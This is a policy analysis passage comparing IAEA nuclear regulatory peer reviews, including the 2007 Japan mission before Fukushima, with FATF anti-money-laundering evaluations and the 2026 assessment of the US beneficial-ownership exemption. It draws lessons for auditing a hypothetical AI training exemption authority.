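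Belgium's follow-up mission took place from 23 to 27 March 2026. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Mission Recognizes Belgium's Continued Commitment to Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2026) reports praise for the regulator's professionalism and contains no criticism of its independence.

| Country | First mission | Recommendations closed at follow-up | Suggestions closed at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
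| United States | 2010 | 1 of 2 (2014) | 19 of 20 (2014) |
| United Kingdom | 2019 | 19 of 24 (2024) | 10 of 19 (2024) |
| Belgium | 2023 | 8 of 17 (2026) | 14 of 15 (2026) |

Belgium had closed nearly all its suggestions but fewer than half its recommendations, even though recommendations are the findings that concern unmet requirements. One likely reason is that recommendations more often require action from people outside the regulator. For example, the Belgian regulator had to get the employment ministry's support to address findings on occupational safety. So far, the two have planned joint measures to protect pregnant and breastfeeding workers.

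The American figures look best, but they are the weakest evidence that the reviews had an effect, because the mission covered one part of the system and found little wrong with it. It praised 25 good practices, more than all its criticisms combined. In Britain and Belgium, governments did much of what foreign reviewers asked without any threat of a penalty. They would probably have done some of it anyway, since a self-assessment already lists the gaps officials know about.

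### What reviewers told Japan in 2007

In June 2007, ten regulators from nine countries, including the United States, China, France and South Korea, spent six days reviewing how Japan regulated its nuclear power plants. André-Claude Lacoste, head of the French regulator, led the team, and Japan's regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), hosted it.

NISA was a special agency attached to the energy agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Both the ministry and the energy agency also promoted nuclear power, and the minister signed reactor licences. Under the IAEA's requirements, states had to keep their regulators effectively independent of bodies that promote nuclear technology.

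The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency and met the requirement. It noted that the law obliged the minister to put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted. Its only finding on independence was a suggestion that the law could reflect it more clearly in future.

The team was firmer about other weaknesses. Japanese law limited inspections to set periods, and outside those periods inspectors sometimes relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the power company to do their work. The reviewers recommended allowing inspections at any time. They also recommended that NISA clarify its authority to shut down a plant for poor performance, and that Japan clarify how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that double-checked NISA's licensing work.

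Japan had no legal rules on accidents more severe than those its plants were designed to withstand, because officials considered preventive measures sufficient. Power companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily. The reviewers reported this but only suggested that NISA continue developing its approach.

The IAEA's reviewers knew that Japanese power companies had falsified data and in some cases covered up incidents. Yet they had the impression that NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator at the time, tended to direct and overrule the companies instead of listening to them. They suggested that NISA and the companies build more mutual understanding and trust.

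### What the inquiries and later missions found

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. That June the Japanese government told the IAEA that NISA's lack of independence from the ministry had hampered the response to the accident.

After 900 hours of hearings, a commission set up by Japan's parliament went further and found that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The term describes a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to control.

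According to the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, part of a separate government inquiry's final report, an official research body had warned in 2002 that an earthquake off Fukushima could cause a large tsunami. Seismologists disagreed about this, and a government disaster panel left the possibility out of its planning. TEPCO estimated the yearly chance of a tsunami exceeding the plant's design at around one in 10,000 and concluded that the risk was not high. An IRRS team would not normally test such an estimate, because it reviews how the regulator works, not one plant's sea defences. The inquiry also pointed out that states are not obliged to adopt the IAEA's safety standards in their own rules.

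In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is affiliated with the environment ministry and also took over the work of the Nuclear Safety Commission. An IRRS team spent 12 days reviewing the new system in January 2016. According to the IAEA, the team found that the NRA had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed more technical competence as Japan prepared to restart reactors.

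The team made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions and identified two good practices. In response, the NRA planned to hire and train more staff and to design a new inspection system, with changes to the law on reactors. The IAEA said a follow-up mission found that Japan had acted on many of the findings. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, reported that the NRA's chairman said then that "neglecting continuous improvement would never be allowed" and called this one of the lessons of the accident.

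### Did the 2007 review miss the problem?

The IAEA's reviewers accurately described NISA's place in government and who signed the licences, but wrongly accepted that it was independent. Their conclusion covered only its independence from the energy agency, whereas the parliamentary commission later found the most serious failure in its relationship with TEPCO. The reviewers had evidence of misconduct by power companies, but thought the problem was that NISA listened to the companies too little.

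The reviewers may have been more worried than their report suggested. When they wrote that the law "could" reflect NISA's independence more clearly, they might have been saying diplomatically that they doubted it was independent. But a foreign government reading the report would have learned that Japan met the requirement, and could not have known whether the reviewers approved or were being polite.

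A captured regulator is easier to recognize after an accident than before one. The parliamentary commission also had advantages the reviewers lacked, above all the time for 900 hours of hearings. Still, the 2007 report contained all the structural facts, and a stricter team could have concluded from them that a regulator inside a ministry promoting nuclear power was not independent enough, whatever the law told the minister to do.

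The reviewers did identify the weakness in Japan's inspection rules and recommended a remedy, but they had no power to make Japan adopt it. Japan rebuilt its inspection system only after the 2016 mission, nine years later, when inspection was among the main reforms of its new regulator, the NRA.

The power to enforce its recommendations would have helped the IAEA team with inspections, but not with the regulator's independence or severe accidents, because the team had asked for so little on either. An audit of an AI exemption authority could fail in the same way if the authority belonged to the ministry responsible for winning the AI race and the auditors accepted a legal promise to put safety first.

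### The European Union's duty to invite reviewers

European Union members have less choice about hosting reviews. The EU's nuclear safety directive, adopted in 2009 and strengthened in 2014 after Fukushima, requires each member state to assess its own regulator and invite an international peer review at least once every ten years. The state must report the outcome to the European Commission and the other members. States usually meet the peer review requirement by hosting an IRRS mission.

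Where reviews are optional, a government that expects a bad result can choose not to ask for one, and a government that does ask may seem to be admitting a problem. EU law requires every member state to invite reviewers, so an invitation does not suggest a problem, and the Commission can take a state to court for failing to invite them. Reporting the outcome also gives other governments some information, even if the host keeps the full report from the public.

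EU members have a legal duty to host these reviews, but that duty doesn't make the reviewers' recommendations binding. The host still negotiates the scope, and the team depends on the host for most of its information. Belgium, an EU member, had nine recommendations open after three years. Britain was also a member when it hosted its 2019 mission, but it invited the follow-up four years after leaving, so the legal duty can't be the only reason governments take part.

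The schedule is a burden, especially for EU states, which must also host reviews of how they manage radioactive waste. At the 2023 workshop Mikulas Turner, a Slovak regulatory official, called the double obligation a challenge. Seven EU countries had held the two missions back to back. Participants wanted countries that had already hosted two full reviews to have a shorter list of topics, chosen by analysing the remaining gaps. That would save work, but it would also make it easier for a host to steer reviewers away from an awkward subject.

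### The case for voluntary peer review

Supporters of the IRRS argue that officials speak more freely to colleagues than to inspectors. The 2007 mission to Japan partly supports this. The reviewers praised NISA's staff for their openness, and they learned during the visit about the gentlemen's agreements and the voluntary preparations for severe accidents. They could have reached a harsher verdict from what Japanese officials told them.

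The reviews also spread knowledge. A regulator has to examine itself before the reviewers arrive, and each reviewer goes home having seen how another country handles the same problems. When NRC staff considered a second American mission, they listed this among the benefits, along with stronger relationships abroad. A compulsory audit might teach as much, but officials would have more reason to be wary of the reviewers' questions.

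The strongest practical argument for IAEA reviews is that a government that would refuse a foreign inspection of its regulator may accept a review, because it helps set the scope and can keep the report private. In 2007, Japan let a review team that included an American and a Chinese regulator question officials and visit a nuclear power station.

But access on these terms can lapse. In 2024, 14 years after its first mission, the United States was still deciding whether to host another. The NRC's staff recommended one on radioactive materials, which would not cover the regulation of operating reactors. The board representing the states that regulate some of those materials advised against taking part because it thought the work would be an undue burden on them. Foreign regulators had also told the NRC that a repeat mission usually took at least as much effort as the first.

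The staff proposed to exclude advanced reactors and fusion under every option it gave the commissioners, partly because the IAEA has no specific standards for them. Reviewers who measure a regulator against agreed standards can assess little when a technology develops faster than the standards, and reviews of an AI exemption authority would face that problem from the start.

Critics can also point out that senior nuclear regulators form a small professional community. By June 2011 Lacoste chaired the IAEA commission that approves draft safety standards, and one of its members was NISA's deputy head. Ramzi Jammal, a senior Canadian regulator, led the follow-up missions to both Britain and Belgium. There is no evidence that either man was lenient for this reason, and experienced reviewers are valuable. But reviewers who expect to serve on committees with the people they review have a reason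 to raise their harsher criticisms privately and soften them in the published report, which is all a rival government would have.

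## How does FATF evaluate national controls on money laundering?

Money laundering means disguising the profits of crime so that they look legal. Criminals can move money abroad in minutes, so one country's weak controls expose other countries, even those with careful banks. FATF therefore has its member countries examine one another's controls. Regional bodies affiliated with it do the same for most of the rest of the world, and under FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023) they should use the same or similar procedures.

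Governments find these reviews, called mutual evaluations, harder to avoid than an IAEA mission. FATF grades each country and publishes the grades. Under FATF's procedures, a country that stays out of the system or does not allow timely publication of its report is reviewed for possible inclusion on the public lists. An evaluation also covers much more than one regulator, including criminal law, police, prosecutors, bank supervisors and the unit that receives reports of suspicious payments.

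### Forty recommendations and eleven outcomes

To judge technical compliance, assessors check whether a country has the laws and institutions that FATF's 40 Recommendations require. They separately judge effectiveness by how far the country's system achieves 11 "immediate outcomes". These include understanding the country's risks, cooperating with foreign investigators, supervising banks, prosecuting launderers and recovering criminal money.

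Each judgement has its own four-step scale:

| Technical compliance | Shortcomings | Effectiveness | Improvements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | Minor |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | Moderate |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Fundamental |

"Moderate" effectiveness is a worse result than it sounds, because it means that the country needs major improvements.

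FATF used to concentrate on countries' laws. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains that effectiveness is now the main part of the assessment because experience showed that laws alone were not enough. A parliament can copy a model law in a few weeks, and the police may never use it. FATF also requires the government to show that its system works, rather than requiring assessors to show that it fails.

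FATF's approach would require more than ICAO's questions on exemptions, which a regulator can satisfy with a written policy and a public register. The regulator would also have to produce cases in which it had applied the policy and explain their outcomes.

### What changed in the round that began in 2024

FATF began its fifth round of evaluations in 2024, under a methodology it adopted in 2022. The round is meant to take six years, whereas earlier ones took ten on average, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*. Assessors now put more weight on a country's largest risks. Otherwise a government could build its record in low-risk areas, where it is easier to open investigations and win convictions.

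Reports have also become more specific about what a country must do. Each lists Key Recommended Actions, normally no more than two or three for each weak outcome. Countries have three years to address their deficiencies (FATF, 2022). A country that misses this deadline automatically faces measures that may include public criticism.

FATF's six-year timetable looks achievable. FATF normally discusses two or three reports at each plenary, the meeting of all its members, and holds three plenaries a year. At that rate it would discuss 36 to 54 reports in six years, and it has about 40 members. It adopted the first two reports of the round in October 2025 and seven more by the end of October 2026, a total of nine in four plenaries. It gives priority to countries whose last evaluation is older, whose risks are higher and whose financial sectors are larger. At its 2025 rate, ICAO would need about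 16 years to cover all its members.

### Assessors, documents and the visit

Assessors are national officials trained by FATF or a regional body. FATF's president appoints the team, and the assessed country has no say. For Moneyval, the regional body that covers much of eastern Europe, Council of Europe rules call for five or six experts, including at least one each in law, finance and law enforcement. The rules also bar two countries under evaluation at the same time from supplying each other's assessors, which makes it harder for them to trade lenient reviews.

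The assessed country and FATF's staff agree on a broad timetable at least 18 months before the plenary. Seven months before the visit, the country submits its laws and an account of its risks. Around the same time, FATF invites other members to describe the risks they see there and how well the country has cooperated with them. The assessed country sees this feedback and can respond to it.

A rival government therefore has a formal way to give evidence to the assessors. If auditors of an AI exemption authority worked the same way, State B could submit what it knew about State A's laboratory, and the auditors would have to at least consider it. State A could reply, which would guard against false accusations.

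The assessors then draft their analysis of the laws and send it to the country twice for comment, the second time with provisional ratings. Four months before the visit, the country sends its evidence on the 11 outcomes. Two months before the visit, the assessors reply with further questions and an outline of their first findings.

The visit usually lasts 13 to 16 working days, nine or ten of them for meetings. Assessors can ask to meet banks and other private bodies without a government official in the room, and can restrict a meeting to a single agency. At the end they give officials a written summary of their main preliminary findings. When they rate effectiveness, they should count only results the country had achieved by the end of the visit.

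### Drafts, reviewers and the plenary

FATF leaves at least 29 weeks between the end of the visit and the plenary discussion. Most of that time goes on exchanges with the country:

1. The assessors write a first draft with ratings in about five weeks, and the country has four weeks to comment.
2. They take another four weeks to revise it. The second draft goes to the country and to independent reviewers from other countries, who have three weeks to respond.
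3. The assessors and the country meet, at least nine weeks before the plenary, to settle remaining disagreements.
4. Six weeks before the plenary, every member receives the draft, along with the country's and the reviewers' comments.
5. A working group picks out usually five, and at most seven, issues for discussion. The plenary then spends three to four hours on the report.

The reviewers check whether the analysis supports the ratings and whether assessors have treated similar countries alike. They can't change the report, but the assessors must answer their substantive comments. At the plenary, members can overrule a proposed rating only by consensus, and the assessed country has no vote.

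Under this rule, a government that dislikes its rating has to win over every other member, which makes a last-minute change difficult. The best time to argue is therefore earlier, when it has to persuade only the assessors. By the time the plenary meets, the country has had at least seven formal chances to comment on drafts or findings.

After a report is adopted, members and regional bodies have two weeks to raise serious quality problems. FATF reopens the report only if at least two of them raise the same concern and it meets a high threshold. If nobody objects, FATF ordinarily publishes the report within six weeks of adoption. FATF publishes every evaluation, including unfavorable ones, whereas a country that hosts an IAEA review can keep its report private.

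### Regular and enhanced follow-up

Countries with good results go into regular follow-up. After three years they report on their own progress, and FATF does not analyse their claims about effectiveness.

Countries with weaker results go into enhanced follow-up, in which experts from other countries check each claim of progress. Enhanced follow-up is not a public warning. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), the United States is in enhanced follow-up after its 2026 evaluation, which rated its transparency on company ownership low.

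If a member in enhanced follow-up hasn't at least largely completed its key actions after three years, then within six months FATF arranges a mission to meet the country's ministers. If that mission finds too little commitment, or the work remains unfinished, FATF publicly declares that the member does not sufficiently comply with its standards. It can then consider suspending the country or ending its membership.

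If a country significantly weakens its system between evaluations, for example by repealing an important part of its law, the FATF plenary may demand a new report on the affected area.

### The thresholds for the grey list

If a country's ratings meet any one of these tests, the plenary must place it in enhanced follow-up or refer it to the process that can lead to the grey list. The figures come from the October 2024 text of FATF's procedures, and the Council of Europe rules, reviewed in May 2026, use the same ones.

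| Ratings | Enhanced follow-up | Referral to the grey-list process |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 Recommendations | 5 or more partially compliant, or 1 or more non-compliant | 15 or more partially compliant or non-compliant |
| Six core Recommendations | 1 or more partially compliant | 3 or more partially compliant or non-compliant |
| 11 outcomes | 6 or more moderate, or 1 or more low | 9 or more moderate or low, with at least 2 low; or 6 or more low |

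The six core Recommendations are numbers 3, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 20. They require countries to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, freeze terrorists' assets, and make banks identify customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

FATF counts failures and treats failures on its core rules more severely. This avoids the main weakness of ICAO's average, which a single grave failure barely changes. A country that did well on 39 Recommendations but failed to make terrorist financing a crime would still go into enhanced follow-up.

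FATF has tightened the technical test for the current round by lowering the threshold from 20 weak ratings to 15, though its *high risk and other monitored jurisdictions* still shows the earlier number.

Any member of FATF or a regional body can nominate a country for review, even if the country hasn't had a bad report. The nomination is based on "direct and specific knowledge", for instance that the country consistently fails to cooperate with foreign investigators.

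### Which countries get priority

FATF does not actively review every country that meets the thresholds. It gives priority to three groups:

- its own members;
- countries that the World Bank classes as high-income, unless they have two banks or fewer;
- countries with more than $10 billion in broad money, a measure that counts cash and most bank deposits.

The other countries go into a pool. Their regional bodies follow their progress, and FATF can take them out of the pool at any time. FATF uses the pool so it can concentrate on countries that could do more damage to the financial system. Under the earlier rules, the threshold for financial assets was $5 billion.

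The poorest states have extra protection. FATF (2024) announced that countries on the United Nations' list of least developed countries would not get priority unless FATF agreed that they posed a significant risk. The procedures reverse this default, since a least developed country that passes the $10 billion mark goes into the pool only if the review group reaches consensus that it does not pose such a risk. FATF expected its reforms to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in this round.

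### Onto the grey list, and beyond it

A country under active review first gets an observation period, usually 12 months, or two years for a least developed country. If it hasn't largely completed its key actions by then, FATF draws up a revised plan with deadlines and asks senior politicians to commit to it. Once the country agrees and the plenary adopts the plan, FATF adds the country to its public grey list.

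FATF can move a country to its blacklist if the country refuses to commit itself or makes too little progress. It then asks governments to have their banks apply extra checks to business connected with that country. If this doesn't work, FATF can call for countermeasures, such as limits on dealings with the country's banks. In October 2026 the blacklist contained Iran and North Korea, for which FATF calls for countermeasures, and Myanmar, for which it asks only for extra checks, according to The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Grey-listing alone does not oblige banks to apply extra checks to every customer with a link to the country.

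FATF needs consensus for all its public statements, so one dissenting member can keep a harsh rating in place. In listing decisions, however, the rule may protect the country concerned, because a few members can delay a warning by withholding agreement.

### How four countries left the list in October 2026

FATF takes a country off the grey list once it has completed its plan and shown that the changes will last. A team of at least five people visits the country, normally for two days, and meets officials, private firms and a minister. It checks that the reforms are in place, that the country is sustaining them and that the government still supports them. If the team's report is favourable, FATF can remove the country from the list after its next review meeting.

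On 30 October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco from its grey list. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports the main reasons FATF's president, Giles Thomson, gave. Bulgaria had improved its company transparency and its money laundering investigations, and Monaco was seizing more property it suspected came from crime. Côte d'Ivoire was cooperating better with other countries. The Democratic Republic of Congo had become better at identifying and investigating terrorist financing.

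Côte d'Ivoire's removal from the grey list took two years. FATF listed the country on 25 October 2024, and the country agreed to a plan covering supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. On 19 June 2026 FATF found the plan substantially complete, which allowed the visit to go ahead, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

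A two-day visit can confirm that a country has carried out its agreed plan, but it can't repeat an evaluation that took assessors about three weeks on site. Removal therefore doesn't mean that a country would now earn good ratings on all 11 outcomes. ICAO's validation missions have the same limit. Thomson stressed that the four countries would keep working with their regional bodies before their next evaluations.

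### Austria's ratings and those of the poorest countries

In the current round, FATF has adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore (February 2026), Canada and Türkiye (June), and Mexico and the United States (October). Austria, a rich country with long-established controls, received one high rating, two substantial, eight moderate and no low ratings, according to Kurier's *FATF-Bericht*. Compared with 2016, it improved on four outcomes and fell from substantial to moderate on two.

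Under FATF's rules, eight moderate ratings put a country in enhanced follow-up. The Austrian ministries responsible said they were pleased. FATF's own findings were sharper, as The Straits Times' *Austria falling short in fight against money laundering, says global watchdog* reported:

- the unit that analyses suspicious payments had too few resources and limited operational independence;
- investigators and prosecutors were too few to recover criminal assets reliably;
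- courts had never punished a company for money laundering;
- narrow readings of the offence and high standards of proof held back prosecutions.

FATF's assessors publicly found that an agency of a wealthy member lacked independence, whereas IAEA reviewers in 2007 had accepted that Japan's nuclear regulator was independent. FATF's assessors also had to judge what the agency achieved, so they could not rely only on the law that set it up.

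Thomson said in October 2026 that FATF and its regional bodies had rated 84% of assessed outcomes in the least developed countries as low. Each country is assessed on 11 outcomes, so that is an average of about nine low ratings per country, and six are enough for referral. Almost all of these countries would qualify, so whether most of them reach the grey list depends on the rules on priority and hardly at all on their ratings.

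The figure also suggests that outsiders can learn little from the scale about the weakest systems. A government that has trained its first ten investigators and one that has trained none could both receive a low rating. The rating also doesn't distinguish states that can't afford prosecutors from those that don't want them. The October plenary agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, which would prioritize the reforms with the greatest effect, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

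### Did Austria's ratings soften during negotiation?

FATF keeps draft reports strictly confidential, so outsiders rarely learn how ratings change. Austria is a partial exception. In August 2025 the newspaper Die Presse reported that a draft had rated Austria moderate or low on eight of the 11 outcomes, which would leave it only narrowly off the grey list. By February, according to Die Presse, all the low ratings had become moderate. This account of the draft is second-hand, from Kurier, and FATF sharply criticised the press reports. But the dates fit FATF's procedure, because for a February plenary the visit would normally have ended by late July and provisional ratings would have been circulating in August.

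The draft and final versions both had eight weak outcomes, and only their severity changed. Referral under the mixed test requires nine weak outcomes, including at least two low ones, so Austria would not have been referred under that test in either case. Both versions also met the conditions for enhanced follow-up. The change did give Austria a safer margin. If the draft had two or more low ratings, one more weak outcome would have triggered a referral, but in the final version it would not. Ministers could also say that Austria had no low ratings.

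New reforms should not explain the higher rating, since only results completed by the end of the assessors' visit count. The government might have supplied evidence the assessors had missed, or shown that they had misread its law. Either would be a good reason to raise a rating, and the exchanges exist partly to catch such mistakes. Or the assessors might have given way to a persistent government that they would meet again in other FATF business. The leak is equally consistent with both explanations, and evidence from one country can't establish a pattern.

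FATF's defence rests on its safeguards. The assessors decide which ratings to propose, independent reviewers see the country's objections, and the plenary makes the final decision on the report without a vote from the country concerned. These safeguards protect against open interference, but they don't show the public why a particular rating changed. FATF could settle much of the doubt by publishing the first draft's ratings beside the final ones, with a reason for each change. Governments might then argue harder over the first draft and speak less freely during the visit, but a suspicious rival would probably find the added openness worth it.

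### Do the ratings measure control of crime?

Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so assessors can't calculate what share of it a country stops. Under FATF's procedures, they instead examine what the system produces, such as statistics, data and case studies. Ronald Pol, who studies money laundering policy, has argued that much of what FATF calls outcomes is really activity. The academics Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday have questioned whether anyone can evaluate the controls properly without better data.

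Assessors can't tell from the number of convictions alone what share of laundering a country catches. Suppose criminals run 1,000 laundering schemes in one country and 100 in another, and courts convict one launderer for each scheme detected, 50 in the first country and 25 in the second. The first country has twice as many convictions, but it catches 5% of the schemes, while the second catches 25%. Assessors would need to know the total number of schemes to see this, and criminals hide them. Victims' reports don't fill the gap either. Thomson said that around 70% of people caught by scams never report them.

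FATF assessors judge a country's results against its risks, so a financial centre has to show more than a small farming economy. The current round puts more weight on this than earlier ones did. But assessors start from the government's own account of its risks, then add outside sources and feedback from other countries, which helps with risks that somebody abroad has noticed. A country that overlooks a whole type of laundering may still get credit for dealing well with the types it recognises.

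FATF's method is more convincing when it finds failure. Assessors could see, without estimating Austria's dirty money, that no company there had ever been punished for laundering. If a country has barely investigated anyone, its controls can't be doing much through the courts, whatever the true amount of crime. A high rating is weaker evidence, because a country that investigates and prosecutes many cases may still miss most laundering. ICAO's low scores are likewise stronger evidence than its high ones.

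FATF's ratings cannot show whether better-rated countries have less money laundering. A good test would need a measure of laundering that does not come from the police and bank reports assessors use.

Auditors of an AI exemption authority would have one advantage over FATF's assessors. Every application leaves a file, so the auditors could count both approvals and refusals. They would still have no count of undeclared training runs.

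## What did FATF do about an exemption granted by the United States?

In March 2025 the US Treasury excused almost every company covered by a new law against hidden ownership from complying. FATF assessors visited the country a year later, and FATF published their findings on 1 December 2026. This is the closest real parallel to auditing a regulator's AI training exemptions, because a national agency exempted domestic firms from a rule that other countries had an interest in, and foreign officials then judged whether it had a good reason.

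### The 2016 finding and the law that answered it

A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, and that person's name may not appear in any official record. Criminals exploit this by setting up shell companies, which do no real business, to hold bank accounts or property for them. FATF's Recommendation 24 requires countries to ensure that their authorities can find out who a company's beneficial owner is.

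FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) praised US prosecutors, who were winning more than 1,200 money laundering convictions a year, but found "serious gaps" in investigators' access to ownership information. FATF rated the country non-compliant on Recommendation 24 and gave it a low rating for effectiveness on ownership transparency.

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed on 1 January 2021, required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects information on financial crime. The Act and FinCEN's first rule exempted 23 categories of entity, largely because they were already under federal or state regulation or reported similar information elsewhere, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026). These first exemptions therefore deprived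 investigators of fairly little information.

Reporting began on 1 January 2024. On 26 March, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country's rating on Recommendation 24 by two steps, from non-compliant to largely compliant. FATF's reasons included the Act's ongoing implementation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. receives upgraded rating for beneficial ownership information reporting* (2024). Companies formed before 2024 still had until the end of that year to file, so FATF was rating rules that had barely begun to operate, which is normal for a technical compliance rating. FATF scheduled no further progress report from the United States before the country's next full evaluation.

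### What the Treasury exempted, and why

Court rulings caused confusion about the reporting rules shortly before the filing deadline, and a new administration took office in January 2025. On 26 March 2025, exactly a year after FATF announced the upgrade, the government published FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025). This was an interim final rule, which an agency can issue before collecting comments.

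Companies formed in the United States no longer had to report their owners. Foreign companies registered to do business there still did, but they could leave out owners who were US persons, broadly citizens and residents. Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026) explains that the exemption for American companies applies even if foreigners own them. A foreign criminal who wants to stay off the register can therefore form a new company in an American state instead of registering a foreign one.

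FinCEN announced a final rule on 11 August 2026 that made the exemption permanent from 14 August. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rule lifted a burden from millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security (Bramwell, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*). FinCEN also decided to delete what US persons had already reported. According to Pycraft, who runs an opinion site on offshore finance, FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from American companies before the exemption, and it cited privacy, information security and public trust as reasons for the deletion.

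The burden argument has some merit, because most of the millions of owners who had to file were not criminals. The Treasury's case is also helped by the fact that FinCEN did not check the information companies submitted, so a launderer could have filed a false name. But investigators could have checked a false filing against bank records, and a company that filed nothing would have stood out.

### What the US government's own auditors found

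In a report dated 29 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated that the exemption covered more than 99% of the entities that previously had to report. Most states collect the names of company officers or managers, but these people may not be the real owners, and the amount of information varies from state to state.

GAO also drew on the 2026 risk assessment by the Treasury, the department that granted the exemption. The assessment described shell companies laundering money from drugs, cybercrime and fraud. GAO found that the Treasury had not worked out how to fill the gap in ownership information.

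GAO recommended that the Treasury identify ways to address the risks and give Congress and law enforcement useful information about them, but did not ask it to withdraw the exemption. The Treasury disagreed with the recommendation, which GAO still lists as open.

### What the FATF assessors found

FATF (2026) assessed the United States as it stood during a visit in March 2026. The visit ran from 9 to 27 March, according to Pycraft, whose article quotes the ownership chapter at length. FATF's plenary adopted the report at its 28 to 30 October meeting.

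The United States earned high or substantial ratings on nine of the 11 outcomes and was compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported that American courts convicted 6,441 people of money laundering between 2021 and 2025 and that the authorities recovered more than $18 billion in criminal proceeds. Thomson, FATF's president, called the system world-leading in many respects and urged the country to close the gaps in ownership transparency.

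The other two outcomes, ownership transparency and the supervision of businesses outside finance, both received low ratings. Supervision was rated low because lawyers, accountants and estate agents, among others, still have no comprehensive duties to guard against money laundering.

| | 2016 evaluation | 2024 follow-up | 2026 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 24 (company ownership) | Non-compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |
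| Effectiveness on ownership transparency | Low | Not rated | Low |
| Recommendations at least largely compliant | 30 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Outcomes rated high or substantial | 8 of 11 | Not rated | 9 of 11 |

The assessors recorded that the government had first intended its company ownership rule to cover domestic and foreign companies, and had then exempted domestic ones. They compared the 32 million companies originally in scope with an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year under the narrower rule. They judged that the United States had not shown that the narrower scope was proportionate to the risks.

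FinCEN had published its exemption, given reasons for it and invited comments, so it would have done well on ICAO's questions about procedure. But it did badly with FATF's assessors because they also wanted evidence that the exemption was safe.

The assessors credited the United States with being able to identify owners in complex investigations, but found that scattered information and slow access made it harder to look systematically for companies involved in fraud, drug trafficking and sanctions evasion. This distinction is central to the dispute over the exemption, because a register is most useful for finding companies that nobody has begun to investigate and adds least when detectives already suspect a company and have months to trace its owner. A strong record of convictions is therefore weak evidence of how well a country finds companies that nobody is investigating.

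The report recommends that the United States make ownership information on domestic companies available to federal authorities in good time, which leaves the government some freedom over how to obtain it. It also explicitly recommends removing the exemption for US persons.

The ratings are much less informative than the text. The United States fell only one step on Recommendation 24, from largely to partially compliant, and the exemption may not account for all of that drop because assessors used a newer methodology in 2026. The effectiveness rating could not fall because it was already at the bottom of the scale in 2016. Canada also received a partially compliant rating on company ownership in 2026, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026). That grade alone does not show that the United States had built a register and then exempted nearly everyone from it.

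### Why the United States stayed off the grey list

The United States had far too few weak ratings to meet two of the three tests for entering the grey-list process. It had ten on the Recommendations, where the threshold was 15, and two on outcomes, where the threshold was six.

The remaining test, three weak ratings on core Recommendations, is harder to check because the published totals do not show which Recommendations received the ten weak ratings. Two were for Recommendations 24 and 25, on the ownership of companies and trusts, which are not core Recommendations. A referral would have required three of the other eight to be for core Recommendations. FATF announced enhanced follow-up, and The National Law Review notes that FATF added no country to the grey list that October.

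Hidden ownership counts directly towards only two of the 40 Recommendations and one of the 11 outcomes. A country that did well elsewhere could abolish ownership reporting and stay far from the thresholds for grey-list referral. No single failure of effectiveness, however serious, triggers a referral through the ratings.

The United States would have been in enhanced follow-up even without the exemption. Its low rating for supervising businesses outside finance was enough on its own, and so were its nine other weak ratings on the Recommendations, even if Recommendation 24 had stayed at largely compliant. The country had also been in enhanced follow-up after 2016, when it had no register from which to grant exemptions.

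The three-year plan wasn't a special penalty either. Canada's 2026 evaluation put the country in regular follow-up, but it also has three years to complete its 12 key actions, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026). The exemption's formal consequences were therefore a lower grade and one more action to complete.

### Twenty months from exemption to finding

The interim rule appeared on 26 March 2025, and the FATF report followed 615 days later, or just over 20 months, on 1 December 2026. The assessors finished their visit 366 days after the rule appeared, and drafting, negotiation, adoption and publication took the other 249 days.

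FATF's procedures leave at least 29 weeks between the end of a visit and the plenary, so it could not have gone much faster than the about 31 weeks it took in this case. During that time, FinCEN made the exemption permanent. The assessors could only record the change in a footnote because they were judging the system as it had stood in March.

The timing was also lucky, because the exemption came about a year before an evaluation that was already due. If the Treasury had issued it in April 2026, just after the assessors left, the next full evaluation might not have come until about 2032 on a six-year cycle. FATF's plenary can demand an earlier report when a country weakens its system, but it would first have to agree to do so. Until the new evaluation, the latest published US rating on company ownership was still the favourable one from 2024, although the Treasury had removed much of the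 basis for it.

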